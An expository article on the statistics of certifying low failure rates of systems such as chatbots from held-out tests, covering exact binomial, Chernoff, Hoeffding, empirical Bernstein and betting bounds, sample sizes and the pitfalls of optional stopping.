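# Certifying low failure rates from held-out tests

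## What does a held-out test certify, and what must be assumed?

A held-out test measures how often a system fails by running it on cases that weren't used to build it. The tester counts the failures and uses the count to calculate an upper confidence bound, which the true failure rate exceeds only if the test happened to produce unusually few failures. The method treats the system as a black box, so the same calculation works for a spam filter, a medical device or a language model.

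Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot misstates the refund policy. It draws 300 questions at random from those customers send, asks the chatbot each one once, and finds no wrong answers. The company can then state with 95% confidence that the chatbot's failure rate on such questions is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, each answer would have a 99% chance of being correct, and all 300 would be correct with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make this result even less likely. So either the rate is below 1%, or the company has seen a result that had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

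A test of 300 questions without a failure does not show that the chatbot never fails. A chatbot that fails on one question in 1,000 would answer all 300 without a failure about 74% of the time, and one that fails on one in 200 would do so about 22% of the time. The test also does not show that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, though many people read "95% confidence" that way.

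*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) makes a claim of the same form about software that translates plain-English descriptions into SysMLv2, a formal language for engineering designs. In all 604 trials, the software's final output had no conformance errors, which puts its failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. The paper limits this claim to cases from the mixture it evaluated, which spanned four language-model backends, and does not extend it to arbitrary English input.

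### What the tester has to pin down

A failure rate is specific to a system, a source of inputs and a definition of failure, and changing any of these can change the rate.

For a language model, "the system" includes the exact model version, the standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, the sampling settings that control how random the word choice is, and any filter or tool around the model. In the SysMLv2 case, the system is a loop that keeps refining the output until it conforms, so the 604 successes put no bound on how often the first draft is wrong.

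The input distribution specifies which inputs can occur and how often, such as the questions customers send in an ordinary month. It is different from a fixed list of test questions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical model for AI evaluations. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the model, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", the performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The bounds discussed here concern the wider population.

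The failure criterion is a rule that sorts every output into failure or non-failure. It must be set before the test and be precise enough that two people applying it would agree. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also calls for a precise, operational definition of what an evaluation measures, set in advance. It lists what a test protocol must settle: which cases to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs. This list is a useful check on the other items too.

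### Why the number of failures is binomial

Let p be the probability that the system fails on one new case from the distribution. Some questions are much harder than others, and a model that samples its words may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. But if every test uses a freshly drawn question and one response, each test has the same probability p of failure before its question is drawn, because p is an average over all the questions that might come up and all the responses the model might give.

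Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, accordingly treats each test case as the flip of a biased coin. Take n independent flips. Any particular sequence with k failures and n − k passes has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, because independence allows the separate probabilities to be multiplied. The number of such sequences is "n choose k", the number of ways to place k failures among n tests. Hence

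P(exactly k failures) = (n choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which is the binomial distribution. With k = 0 and n = 300 it reduces to (1 − p)³⁰⁰, the expression behind the chatbot example.

The formula contains only n and p, with no term for the shape of the input distribution or the system's inner workings. Langford's theorem therefore holds for every distribution and every classifier (a system that sorts inputs into two classes), so a tester can bound a neural network's failure rate without knowing how the network works.

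### An estimate and a guarantee

The natural estimate of p is the observed share of failures, k/n. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) shows that this estimate is right on average and has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the chatbot's true rate is 0.5%, then with 300 tests the standard deviation is about 0.4%, nearly as large as the rate itself, and the estimate would be zero in 22% of such sets of 300 tests.

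An estimate is a single best figure that makes no allowance for a lucky sample. A guarantee must allow for one, so it takes the form of a bound with a stated chance of being false. When failures are rare, an estimate is a poor substitute for a guarantee. A common recipe for error bars takes the observed failure rate and adds two standard deviations computed from the same data. With no failures in 300 tests, the observed variance is zero, so the interval has zero width. Langford objects to the recipe because a perfect score on a finite test should never produce such an interval. The exact binomial bound, whose formula is in the next section, avoids the problem.

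An upper bound of 1% is not evidence that the true rate is near 1%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful output, the exact method gives a lower bound of zero. A run of 300 tests with no failures is compatible with a true rate of 0.9%, one in a billion, or zero.

### What the 95% refers to

The confidence level, written 1 − δ, describes the procedure that produces the bound. If we repeated the test many times, drawing 300 fresh questions and computing a new bound each time, the failure rate would stay the same but the bound would vary. At a confidence level of 95%, at least 95% of those bounds would be true. The allowed share of false bounds, δ, is then 5%.

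Once the company has its 300 results, the bound is a particular number that is either true or false. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call it the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" to apply the procedure's 95% to a single result. They illustrate the fallacy with a deliberately silly procedure that takes two measurements of some quantity. If the first is larger, the procedure reports that the true average lies somewhere on the whole number line; otherwise it reports an empty interval. It is right half the time, so it is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees a particular report knows for certain whether that report is right.

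The fallacy can mislead people in testing too. Suppose a lab examines 10,000 systems, of which 9,900 fail on 2% of cases and 100 fail on 0.1%, and runs 300 fresh tests on each. About 23 of the poor systems and about 74 of the good ones will pass every test, the poor ones by luck. The lab reports a failure rate below 1% for all 97, and the report is false for 23 of them, nearly a quarter. The procedure is still sound, because fewer than 2% of the bounds are false over all 10,000 systems, including those that failed some tests and so received higher bounds.

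To calculate the probability that a system with a clean result has a failure rate below 1%, the testing house needs to know the mix of good and poor systems it started with. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that any such probability requires a prior distribution, an assumption about how likely different values were before the test. They also warn against selective reporting. If the testing house published only its clean results, nearly a quarter of its published bounds would be false, even though it had computed every one correctly.

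Misreadings of this kind persist. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* argues that the meaning of a confidence interval becomes "impossible to describe" once actual numbers replace the formula.

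That seems too pessimistic here. Morey and colleagues explain that Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory in the 1930s, meant it as a rule of conduct that limits how often its user is wrong. Read this way, the bound means that if a system is approved only after 300 tests without a failure, one with a failure rate of 1% or more will be approved at most 4.9% of the time, whatever mix of systems is submitted. The rule does not determine what share of approved systems have failure rates that high, because that depends on the mix.

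### Making several statements at once

A tester often wants several bounds to hold at the same time, for example one for wrong refund terms and another for leaked personal data. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several statements is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false.

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A), since the two parts do not overlap.

P(B without A) ≤ P(B), so P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

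Adding one event at a time extends the result to any number K of events. So five bounds at 99% confidence each all hold together with at least 95% confidence. The proof doesn't assume independence, so it applies even when all five bounds are computed from the same 300 conversations, as they often will be. However, the allowances for error add up. With twenty bounds at 95% each, they sum to 100%, and the union bound gives no joint guarantee.

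### The conditions

The 5% allowance covers bad luck in the draw of test cases and nothing else. For the rest, the guarantee depends on three conditions.

1. **The system was fixed before its makers saw the test data.** Langford describes a game in which a learner commits to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples, and a verifier then evaluates it on them. The condition fails when test questions have leaked into a model's training data, or when a developer rewrites the instructions after seeing the results and counts again on the same questions.

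2. **The cases are independent draws from the distribution of interest.** It fails when the 300 questions are thirty rewordings each of ten originals, or when employees write them and customers will use the chatbot.

3. **The grader recognises failures correctly.** It fails when the person or program marking the answers passes a wrong one because it sounds right.

A tester can enforce the first condition by keeping the data out of developers' reach. For example, NIST (2026) has set up a testing programme that runs volunteers' models on blind data in a sequestered environment. The second condition, independent drawing, is harder to verify. Langford calls it the only unverifiable assumption in his model. In his example of testing a rain forecast, he considers independence a reasonable but imperfect approximation for days that are well separated. Greenland and colleagues add that random sampling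 is easy to express mathematically but often hard to achieve, because it can depend on a long series of practical steps all going well.

Langford does not need the third condition as a separate assumption, because every example in his model comes with its correct answer. Free-form text has no answer key, so someone has to judge whether a paragraph of advice, for example, is a failure. The failure count is only as accurate as those judgments, and a count of zero doesn't show whether the grader missed any failures.

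### Why a small rate can matter

A failure rate of one in a million is nearly negligible for a single user, but not for the operator of a large service. By the union bound, a person who asks 1,000 questions has at most a 0.1% chance of meeting a failure. At 100 million uses a day, the same rate produces an average of 100 failures a day. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024. At that volume, a one-in-a-million rate would mean about 2,500 failures a day.

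Whether that is tolerable depends on what counts as a failure. A hundred failures a day would hardly matter if each were a clumsy sentence, but they would if each gave usable instructions for making a poison. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give only safe responses in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

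For a system used 100 million times a day, 300 clean tests certify very little. A bound of 1% still allows up to a million failures a day. It is also hard to distinguish very low failure rates with 300 tests. A system that fails once in a million uses passes all 300 tests 99.97% of the time and would fail about 100 times a day in service. One that fails ten times as often still passes all 300 tests 99.7% of the time, but would fail about 1,000 times a day.

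## How is an upper bound on the failure rate computed?

Suppose the company with the refund chatbot runs a larger test. It draws 10,000 fresh questions and finds two wrong answers, so the observed failure rate is 0.02%. Common formulas for the 95% upper bound give values from 0.043% to 1.24%. The lowest value is too low to be a valid 95% guarantee, while the highest is valid but much looser than necessary.

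### The exact binomial bound

Clopper and Pearson published the exact binomial bound in 1934. Their method calculates, for each possible failure rate, the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed. If the chatbot's true rate were 0.05%, the company would expect five failures in 10,000 tests and see two or fewer about 12.5% of the time. This chance is 6.2% at a true rate of 0.06% and 3.0% at 0.07%. It is exactly 5% at a rate of 0.063%, so 0.063% is the exact 95% upper bound.

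In general, write F(k; p) for the probability of k or fewer failures in n tests:

F(k; p) = Σ (n choose j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

For a fixed k below n, F decreases from 1 to 0 as p increases from 0 to 1. The exact bound U(k) is the largest p for which F(k; p) is at least δ. Statisticians call this "inverting the binomial tail" because it starts from a probability, δ, and finds the failure rate p that gives it.

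*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, contains a short proof that the method works for lower limits. The same argument applies to upper limits. Let p be the true failure rate. The bound U(k) is below p, and therefore false, exactly when F(k; p) < δ. Since F grows with k, the counts that satisfy this inequality run from 0 up to some k*. The probability of seeing k* or fewer failures is F(k*; p), which is less than δ by the choice of k*. If no count satisfies the inequality, the bound is never false. The proof uses no approximation, so it holds for every n and every p.

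The proof also shows why the method is conservative. Failures come in whole numbers, so the chance of a false bound is usually below δ. With 300 tests and a true rate of 1%, the 95% bound is false 4.9% of the time. If the true rate is 0.9%, the bound is never false, because even zero failures give a bound of 0.99%. If the true rate is 1.5%, the bound is false only when there are no failures, which happens 1.1% of the time.

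Software usually computes the bound in another form. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, writes it as the 1 − δ quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, a standard distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. To see why the two forms agree, suppose a computer draws n random numbers between 0 and 1 and records a failure for each one below p. There are k or fewer failures exactly when the (k + 1)-th smallest number is at least p. That number follows the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, so the value of p that gives k or fewer failures with probability δ is the distribution's 1 − δ quantile. For the company's test, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, 3, 9998) returns 0.00063.

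Testers have to check whether a program reports a one-sided or a two-sided result. A two-sided interval divides the allowance for error equally between its two ends (*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, 2013). The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is therefore a 97.5% upper bound, which is 0.072% for the company. A tester who needs only a 95% upper bound should use the one-sided version, or the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval.

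### When no test fails

With k = 0 the sum has a single term, and the bound solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. Hence

U(0) = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If 300 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99% at 95% confidence. The SysMLv2 translator made no errors in 604 trials, so its upper bound is 0.495% at 95% confidence and 0.76% at 99% confidence.

A simpler formula follows from the fact that 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ. This makes (1 − p)ⁿ at most e⁻ᵖⁿ, and setting e⁻ᵖⁿ equal to δ gives

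p = ln(1/δ)/n.

The approximation ln(1/δ)/n is always slightly above the exact bound, so it is safe to use. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, which gives the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* gives the example of a proofreader who reads 20 pages without finding a typo. By the rule of three, the share of pages with typos is below 15%. The exact bound is 13.9%, and the gap between the two shrinks as n grows.

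The rule is best known from medicine, where small studies of a treatment often end without a serious complication. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in a 1983 article on interpreting such "zero numerators". A surgeon who has performed an operation 50 times without a death can claim a death rate below about 6%, if future patients resemble past ones.

The 3 in the rule applies to 95% confidence and zero failures. With zero failures, it rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%. At 95% confidence, it rises to about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three, as long as the failures are a small share of the tests. Finding a typo therefore raises the bound in the proofreading article. With one faulty page in 20, the exact bound is 21.6%, though a reader of the article wondered whether it would fall from 3/20 to 1/20.

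### The Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds

The exact bound needs a computer or a table. Chernoff's bound, from 1952, replaces the binomial sum with a single expression. It is a little looser, but its derivation leads to Hoeffding's bound and shows where that bound loses so much tightness. The derivation here follows Langford.

Let X be the number of failures and s any positive number. The event X ≤ k is the same as the event e^(−sX) ≥ e^(−sk). Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with probability at most its average divided by c. Applied here, it gives

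P(X ≤ k) ≤ e^(sk) · E[e^(−sX)],

where E stands for the average. Because the tests are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and

P(X ≤ k) ≤ e^(sk) · (p·e^(−s) + 1 − p)ⁿ.

This holds for every positive s, so we can pick the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. Writing q for the observed share k/n, which must lie below p, the best choice is e^s = p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)). Substituting it gives Chernoff's bound on the tail:

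P(X ≤ k) ≤ e^(−n·KL(q‖p)), with KL(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The relative entropy KL(q‖p) measures how poorly a failure rate p fits an observed share q. It is zero when p = q and grows as p moves away from q. For k failures in n tests, the Chernoff upper bound on the failure rate is the largest p for which KL(k/n‖p) is at most ln(1/δ)/n. For two failures in 10,000 tests, this bound is 0.077%, compared with 0.063% for the exact bound. With no failures, KL(0‖p) is −ln(1 − p), and the Chernoff bound equals the exact one.

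Hoeffding's bound comes from simplifying KL. As p moves up from q, KL grows at the rate (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The denominator p(1 − p) is the variance of one yes/no result and is never more than 1/4. So KL grows at least as fast as 4(p − q), and adding up this growth from q to p gives KL(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)². If KL is at most ln(1/δ)/n, then

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The formula is simple enough to compute on a pocket calculator. For the company's test, it gives a margin of 1.22 percentage points and a bound of 1.24%, about twenty times the exact bound.

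### Why Hoeffding's margin shrinks more slowly

Hoeffding's bound is loose for low failure rates because it uses a variance of 1/4 for every system, which is correct only for a system that fails half the time. In 10,000 tests, the observed failure rate of such a system has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. For a system that fails on three cases in 10,000, the standard deviation is about 0.017 points, but the formula makes the same allowance for sampling error.

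To do better for rare failures, we can use the fact that p(1 − p) is at most p. The same reasoning then gives KL(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), and solving for p yields a bound that Langford also lists:

p ≤ q + √(2q·ln(1/δ)/n) + 2·ln(1/δ)/n.

When no test fails, q is zero, so the square-root term vanishes and the remaining margin is proportional to 1/n. When failures remain a constant share of the tests as n grows, the square-root term dominates and the margin shrinks as 1/√n. For the company's two failures, this formula gives 0.115%.

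Hoeffding's bound becomes looser relative to the exact bound as the number of tests grows. Going from 100 tests without a failure to 10,000 cuts Hoeffding's bound by a factor of ten, from 12.2% to 1.22%, and the exact bound by a factor of nearly a hundred, from 2.95% to 0.030%.

Hoeffding's bound is much closer to the exact bound when failures are common. Langford's rain forecaster errs on 38 of 100 days. At 90% confidence, the two-sided Hoeffding interval for its error rate runs from 0.26 to 0.50, and the exact interval runs from 0.30 to 0.47.

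### Losses between 0 and 1

Sometimes the grader gives each answer a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of its statements that are false. The quantity to bound is then the average loss over the input distribution. There is no longer a count of failures, so the binomial formula does not apply directly. The Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds still hold, with the average observed loss in place of k/n.

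But neither Hoeffding's bound nor Chernoff's uses the observed variation in the losses. Take 10,000 answers with an average loss of 2% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's bound is 3.22% and Chernoff's is 2.36%. Chernoff's bound has to hold even for the most variable losses with this average, where 2% of answers have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. Those losses would have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, nearly three times the observed one.

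*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) shows how to get a tighter bound when the variance is low, without knowing the variance in advance. The proof combines two statements.

1. **A bound that uses the true variance.** Bennett's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average exceeds the observed average by at most √(2V·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n), where V is the true variance of one loss.
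2. **A bound on that variance.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation √V exceeds the observed one by at most √(2·ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

Each statement gets half of the allowance for error, so by the union bound both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. This turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ). Putting the bound on √V into Bennett's inequality and rounding up slightly gives the empirical Bernstein bound:

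true average ≤ observed average + √(2Vₙ·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where Vₙ is the variance of the observed losses. In the example the bound is 2.22%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, notes a later refinement by Gao and Zhou, who replaced n − 1 with n in the last term for samples of five or more.

The last term accounts for not knowing the variance, and it is large in small samples. With 50 answers and the same average and standard deviation, the empirical Bernstein margin is 19.5 percentage points, compared with 17.3 for Hoeffding's. The term also loosens the bound when the method is applied to yes/no failures. For two failures in 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.144%, of which the observed rate contributes 0.020%, the variance term 0.038% and the last term 0.086%.

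### Bounds from betting

In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) construct tighter bounds by imagining a gambler who tries to make money by betting against a wrong hypothesis.

Suppose a gambler wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% for the chatbot. She starts with one dollar and, before each test, bets all her money that the answer will be correct. The odds are set to be fair if the failure rate is 1%, so each correct answer pays 1/0.99 dollars for every dollar staked. After 300 correct answers, she has 1/0.99³⁰⁰, or about 20.4 dollars. If the failure rate were 1%, fair bets would leave her with one dollar on average, and by Markov's inequality her chance of reaching 20 dollars would be at most 5%. She therefore excludes 1% with 95% confidence, as the exact bound does.

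One wrong answer would have bankrupted the bettor, so in general she has to bet less. The full method, stated here for an upper bound on an average loss, is as follows.

1. For every candidate average m between 0 and 1, the gambler opens a separate game with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each observation, she chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/(1 − m). She may use the earlier observations but not the coming one.
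3. When the loss x arrives, her wealth in that game is multiplied by 1 + λ(m − x). She gains if the loss is below m and loses money if it is above.
4. She excludes m if her wealth in that game reaches 1/δ. The upper bound is the largest m that she has not excluded.

In the game for the true average, each multiplier has an expected value of 1 whatever stake she chooses, so she cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of bets, shows that the chance of her wealth in that game ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The result therefore remains valid if she stops early.

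How well the gambler bets affects only how tight the bound is. A good stake is roughly the gap between m and the average loss, divided by the variance. When the losses so far are close together, the gambler can stake more, and her wealth grows faster in the games for wrong candidates. The method therefore adapts to a low variance without a separate bound on the variance.

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's older intervals are special cases of the betting method, but with worse bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas explain that in Hoeffding's case the multiplier averages at most 1 for the true m and often less, so the gambler gives money away. In their simulations of losses with an average of 1/4 and a small variance, betting gave narrower intervals than the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein methods. The paper also presents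 a simpler empirical Bernstein method. In the limit of large samples, Maurer and Pontil's two-sided 95% intervals are about 9% wider than the ones it gives.

For yes/no failures, the advantage disappears. With k failures in n tests, the most that any constant stake could have earned against a failure rate of m is e^(n·KL(k/n‖m)), which reaches 1/δ under the same condition as in Chernoff's bound. If the gambler tunes a constant stake to each m in advance, the company's two failures therefore give an upper bound of 0.077%. A poorly tuned stake gives a higher one.

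### Why the exact bound is the best for yes/no failures

The bounds so far, for two failures in 10,000 tests at 95% confidence, are these:

| Method | Upper bound | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.063% | 630 |
| Chernoff, or betting with a tuned constant stake | 0.077% | 769 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.144% | 1,445 |
| Hoeffding | 1.24% | 12,439 |

No method can lower the values in the first row without breaking the guarantee. Suppose another method gives 0.055% for two failures, and its bound never decreases as the number of failures rises. If the true rate is 0.06%, two or fewer failures occur 6.2% of the time, and the method's bound is then at most 0.055%, which is below the true rate. The guarantee allows this at most 5% of the time. The same argument rules out every value below the exact bound. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal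 confidence intervals on the average success probability*, use similar reasoning and call a bound that cannot be lowered in this way "Buehler-optimal", after the statistician who introduced the criterion.

Balaji reaches the same conclusion from the theory of hypothesis tests. Fewer failures always favour a lower rate over a higher one. By a theorem of Karlin and Rubin, it follows that among non-randomised tests with the same chance of error, the binomial test is the most likely to rule out a given rate when the true rate is lower. Randomising the test by adding a random number to the count could make it less conservative, but two testers with identical results could then report different bounds, which would be hard to defend in a safety certificate.

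Balaji also compared the methods on language models. Seven models attempted school mathematics problems, and three kinds of signal, such as the model's own confidence, scored each solution. The procedure accepted only solutions with scores above a threshold. It chose the threshold so that an upper bound on the error rate among accepted solutions stayed below a target, so a tighter bound let it accept more. With 67 to 158 problems for choosing the threshold and δ = 0.10, the procedure accepted an average of 21.1% of solutions with the exact bound, 15.6% with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound and 8.7% with a betting bound. Neither alternative beat the exact bound for any of the 21 combinations of model and signal.

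Theory predicts this result, because the Hoeffding–Bentkus method takes the smaller of Chernoff's expression and e times the binomial tail, and for yes/no outcomes neither can be smaller than the binomial tail. The experiment therefore adds little to the case for the exact bound, but it does show how much looser the other bounds are at realistic sample sizes.

The optimality argument assumes that every test has the same probability of failure, which is true when each question is a fresh random draw. The probabilities would differ on a fixed list of easy and hard questions. Bancal and Sekatski bound the average failure probability for independent tests of this kind. The binomial formula can be slightly wrong in this case, for example when all but one of the tests fail. Bancal and Sekatski's corrected upper bound is identical to the exact binomial one at 95% confidence when only a handful of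 a large number of tests fail.

### Where the normal approximation goes wrong

The lowest figure at the start of this section, 0.043%, comes from treating the observed share as if it followed a bell curve:

k/n + 1.645 · √(q(1 − q)/n), with q = k/n.

If the chatbot's true failure rate were 0.043%, two or fewer failures would occur about 19% of the time. A valid 95% upper bound would have to be high enough that this probability falls to 5%.

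The normal-approximation formula estimates the spread of the failure count from the observed failures, so a sample with fewer failures than expected makes both the rate and its uncertainty look too small. With two failures, the formula puts the standard deviation of the count at 1.4, but it would be 2.5 if the true rate were at the exact upper bound of 0.063%. The formula also assumes a symmetric bell curve, while the count of rare failures has most of its probability near zero and a long tail to the right.

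When a test contains no failures, the estimated spread is zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero, which is the fault Langford objected to. Good systems often produce tests without failures. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 questions contains no failures 37% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, has the same fault because it can't draw a failure from a sample that has none.

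Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how badly the normal approximation performs in small language-model evaluations. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They also applied the approximation to a benchmark of 20 questions on tool use, where some intervals had zero width and others extended below 0 or above 1.

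The problem is worse for reliable systems than the 92.5% figure suggests. The approximation is least accurate when the true accuracy is near 0 or 1, and that simulation drew the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, so few values were near either end. If a system fails 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 tests, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

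Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice and recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which still uses a bell curve but calculates the spread at each candidate rate instead of the observed one. Its one-sided version gives 0.060% for the company's two failures, close to the exact 0.063%. The Wilson interval is a sensible choice for error bars on a benchmark score, where being right 95% of the time on average may be enough. But a certificate has to hold at whatever low rate the system has, and at some low rates the Wilson bound is wrong more than 5% of the time. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.027%, but a system with a true rate of 0.0275% passes all 10,000 tests 6.4% of the time. The exact bound of 0.030% avoids this problem and is only slightly higher.

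Their other recommendation is a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior, under which every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the test. After k failures in n tests, the failure rate has a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. The 95% quantile of this distribution equals the exact bound for a test with one more case and the same number of failures, so for the company it is again 0.063%. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below this figure. But few developers would accept it for their own system, because it gives a failure rate below 0.1% only a one in a thousand chance before the test, and a rate above 50% an even chance.

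## How many tests does a rate of one in a million take?

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million independent tests without a failure. This follows from the rule of three, because 3/n is one in a million when n is three million.

The table below gives the number of tests at which the exact binomial bound falls to each of the other targets, given how many failures the plan allows.

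| Target failure rate | 95%, no failures | 95%, one | 95%, two | 99%, no failures | 99%, one | 99%, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 459 | 662 | 838 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 4,603 | 6,636 | 8,403 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 46,050 | 66,381 | 84,057 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 | 461,000 | 664,000 | 841,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3.00 million | 4.74 million | 6.30 million | 4.61 million | 6.64 million | 8.41 million |
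| 1 in a billion | 3.00 billion | 4.74 billion | 6.30 billion | 4.61 billion | 6.64 billion | 8.41 billion |

A target ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. With no failures allowed, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests.

At these rates, the number of tests needed depends heavily on the choice of bound. Hoeffding's margin falls to one in a million only after about 1.5 trillion tests, 500,000 times as many as the exact bound needs.

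Many copies of a chatbot can run in parallel, so generating three million answers is fairly easy, but judging them is harder. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A test of this size therefore depends on an automated grader, and on how often that grader misses a failure.

### The chance that a good system passes

Following the table limits the chance of certifying a system that is worse than the target, but not the chance of rejecting one that meets it.

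Suppose the plan for one in a million allows no failures. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the target passes 5% of the time, and one whose rate is a fraction r of the target passes with probability 0.05ʳ. A system that fails once in ten million uses therefore passes 74% of the time. One that fails once in two million uses passes only 22% of the time, although its failure rate is half the target.

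The "power" of a test plan is the chance that a good system passes. Running more tests and allowing some failures raises the power, while the chance of certifying a system whose failure rate equals the target stays at 5%.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2 million | If it is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 31% | 92% |
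| 2 | 6.30 million | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 19.4 million | 82% | over 99.9% |

The three-million-test plan therefore suits a developer whose system fails at no more than a tenth of the target rate. A developer who expects a failure rate of half the target should plan for nearly 20 million tests.

### A plan with 299 tests, and one with 473

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) used the first row of the table to certify a small language model with an added component that reads long streams of events. Each test was a freshly generated "window" of about 43,700 events, and the model passed only if it read every event correctly. The target was a failure rate below 1% per window at 95% confidence.

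The model passed all 299 windows in the first run, which gave an upper bound of 0.997% on its failure rate. Lee then repeated the test on another machine with 299 new windows. One window failed, which raised the bound to 1.58%, and the run missed the target. Lee chose 473 windows for a further run so that it could meet the target with one failure, and fixed the random seeds before setting up the machine. One window failed, and the bound was 0.999%. The run took 54 minutes and cost 63 US cents.

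The model could have produced these mixed results without changing. The three runs had two failures in 1,071 windows, or about 0.2%. A model with that failure rate would pass the 299-window plan only 55% of the time and the 473-window plan 76% of the time. A developer in Lee's position would have done better to start with the larger plan.

Lee reported the runs separately, so readers can see how many attempts the model had. The number of attempts matters because a model with a true failure rate of 1% has up to a 5% chance of passing each valid plan and, by the union bound, up to a 15% chance of passing at least one of three.

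The first run also contained about 13 million events, none of them misread. If the events were independent tests, the bound would be about one misreading in 4.4 million events. But Lee notes that errors within a window may depend on each other, and in one run of another model they clustered near the end of the window. Without independence inside the windows, the certificate guarantees only that the model misreads less than 1% of events on average, because it could misread every event in a failing window.

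### Testing until the bound looks good

After the run with one failure, Lee could have added 174 windows to it instead of starting a new run. If all of them had passed, the total would have been 472 passes out of 473, and the formula would have given the same bound of 0.999%. But this bound would not have had 95% confidence.

A model with a true failure rate of 1% should not get the certificate, but it passes all of the first 299 windows 5.0% of the time. Another 2.6% of the time, it fails exactly one of them and then passes the next 174. A tester who extends the run after one failure therefore issues a false certificate 7.6% of the time. If the tester will extend the run again, to 628 windows with two failures allowed, the rate is 9.3%. A further extension to 773 windows with three failures allowed raises it to 10.7%.

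The chance of certifying this model keeps rising after that, and it approaches 100% if the tester can keep adding tests without limit. The failure count fluctuates around its average, and eventually a stretch with unusually few failures takes the computed bound below 1%.

Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that a fixed-n bound is valid only for a sample size declared in advance. They instead use a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds, one after every test, that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester can therefore look at the results at any time and stop for any reason.

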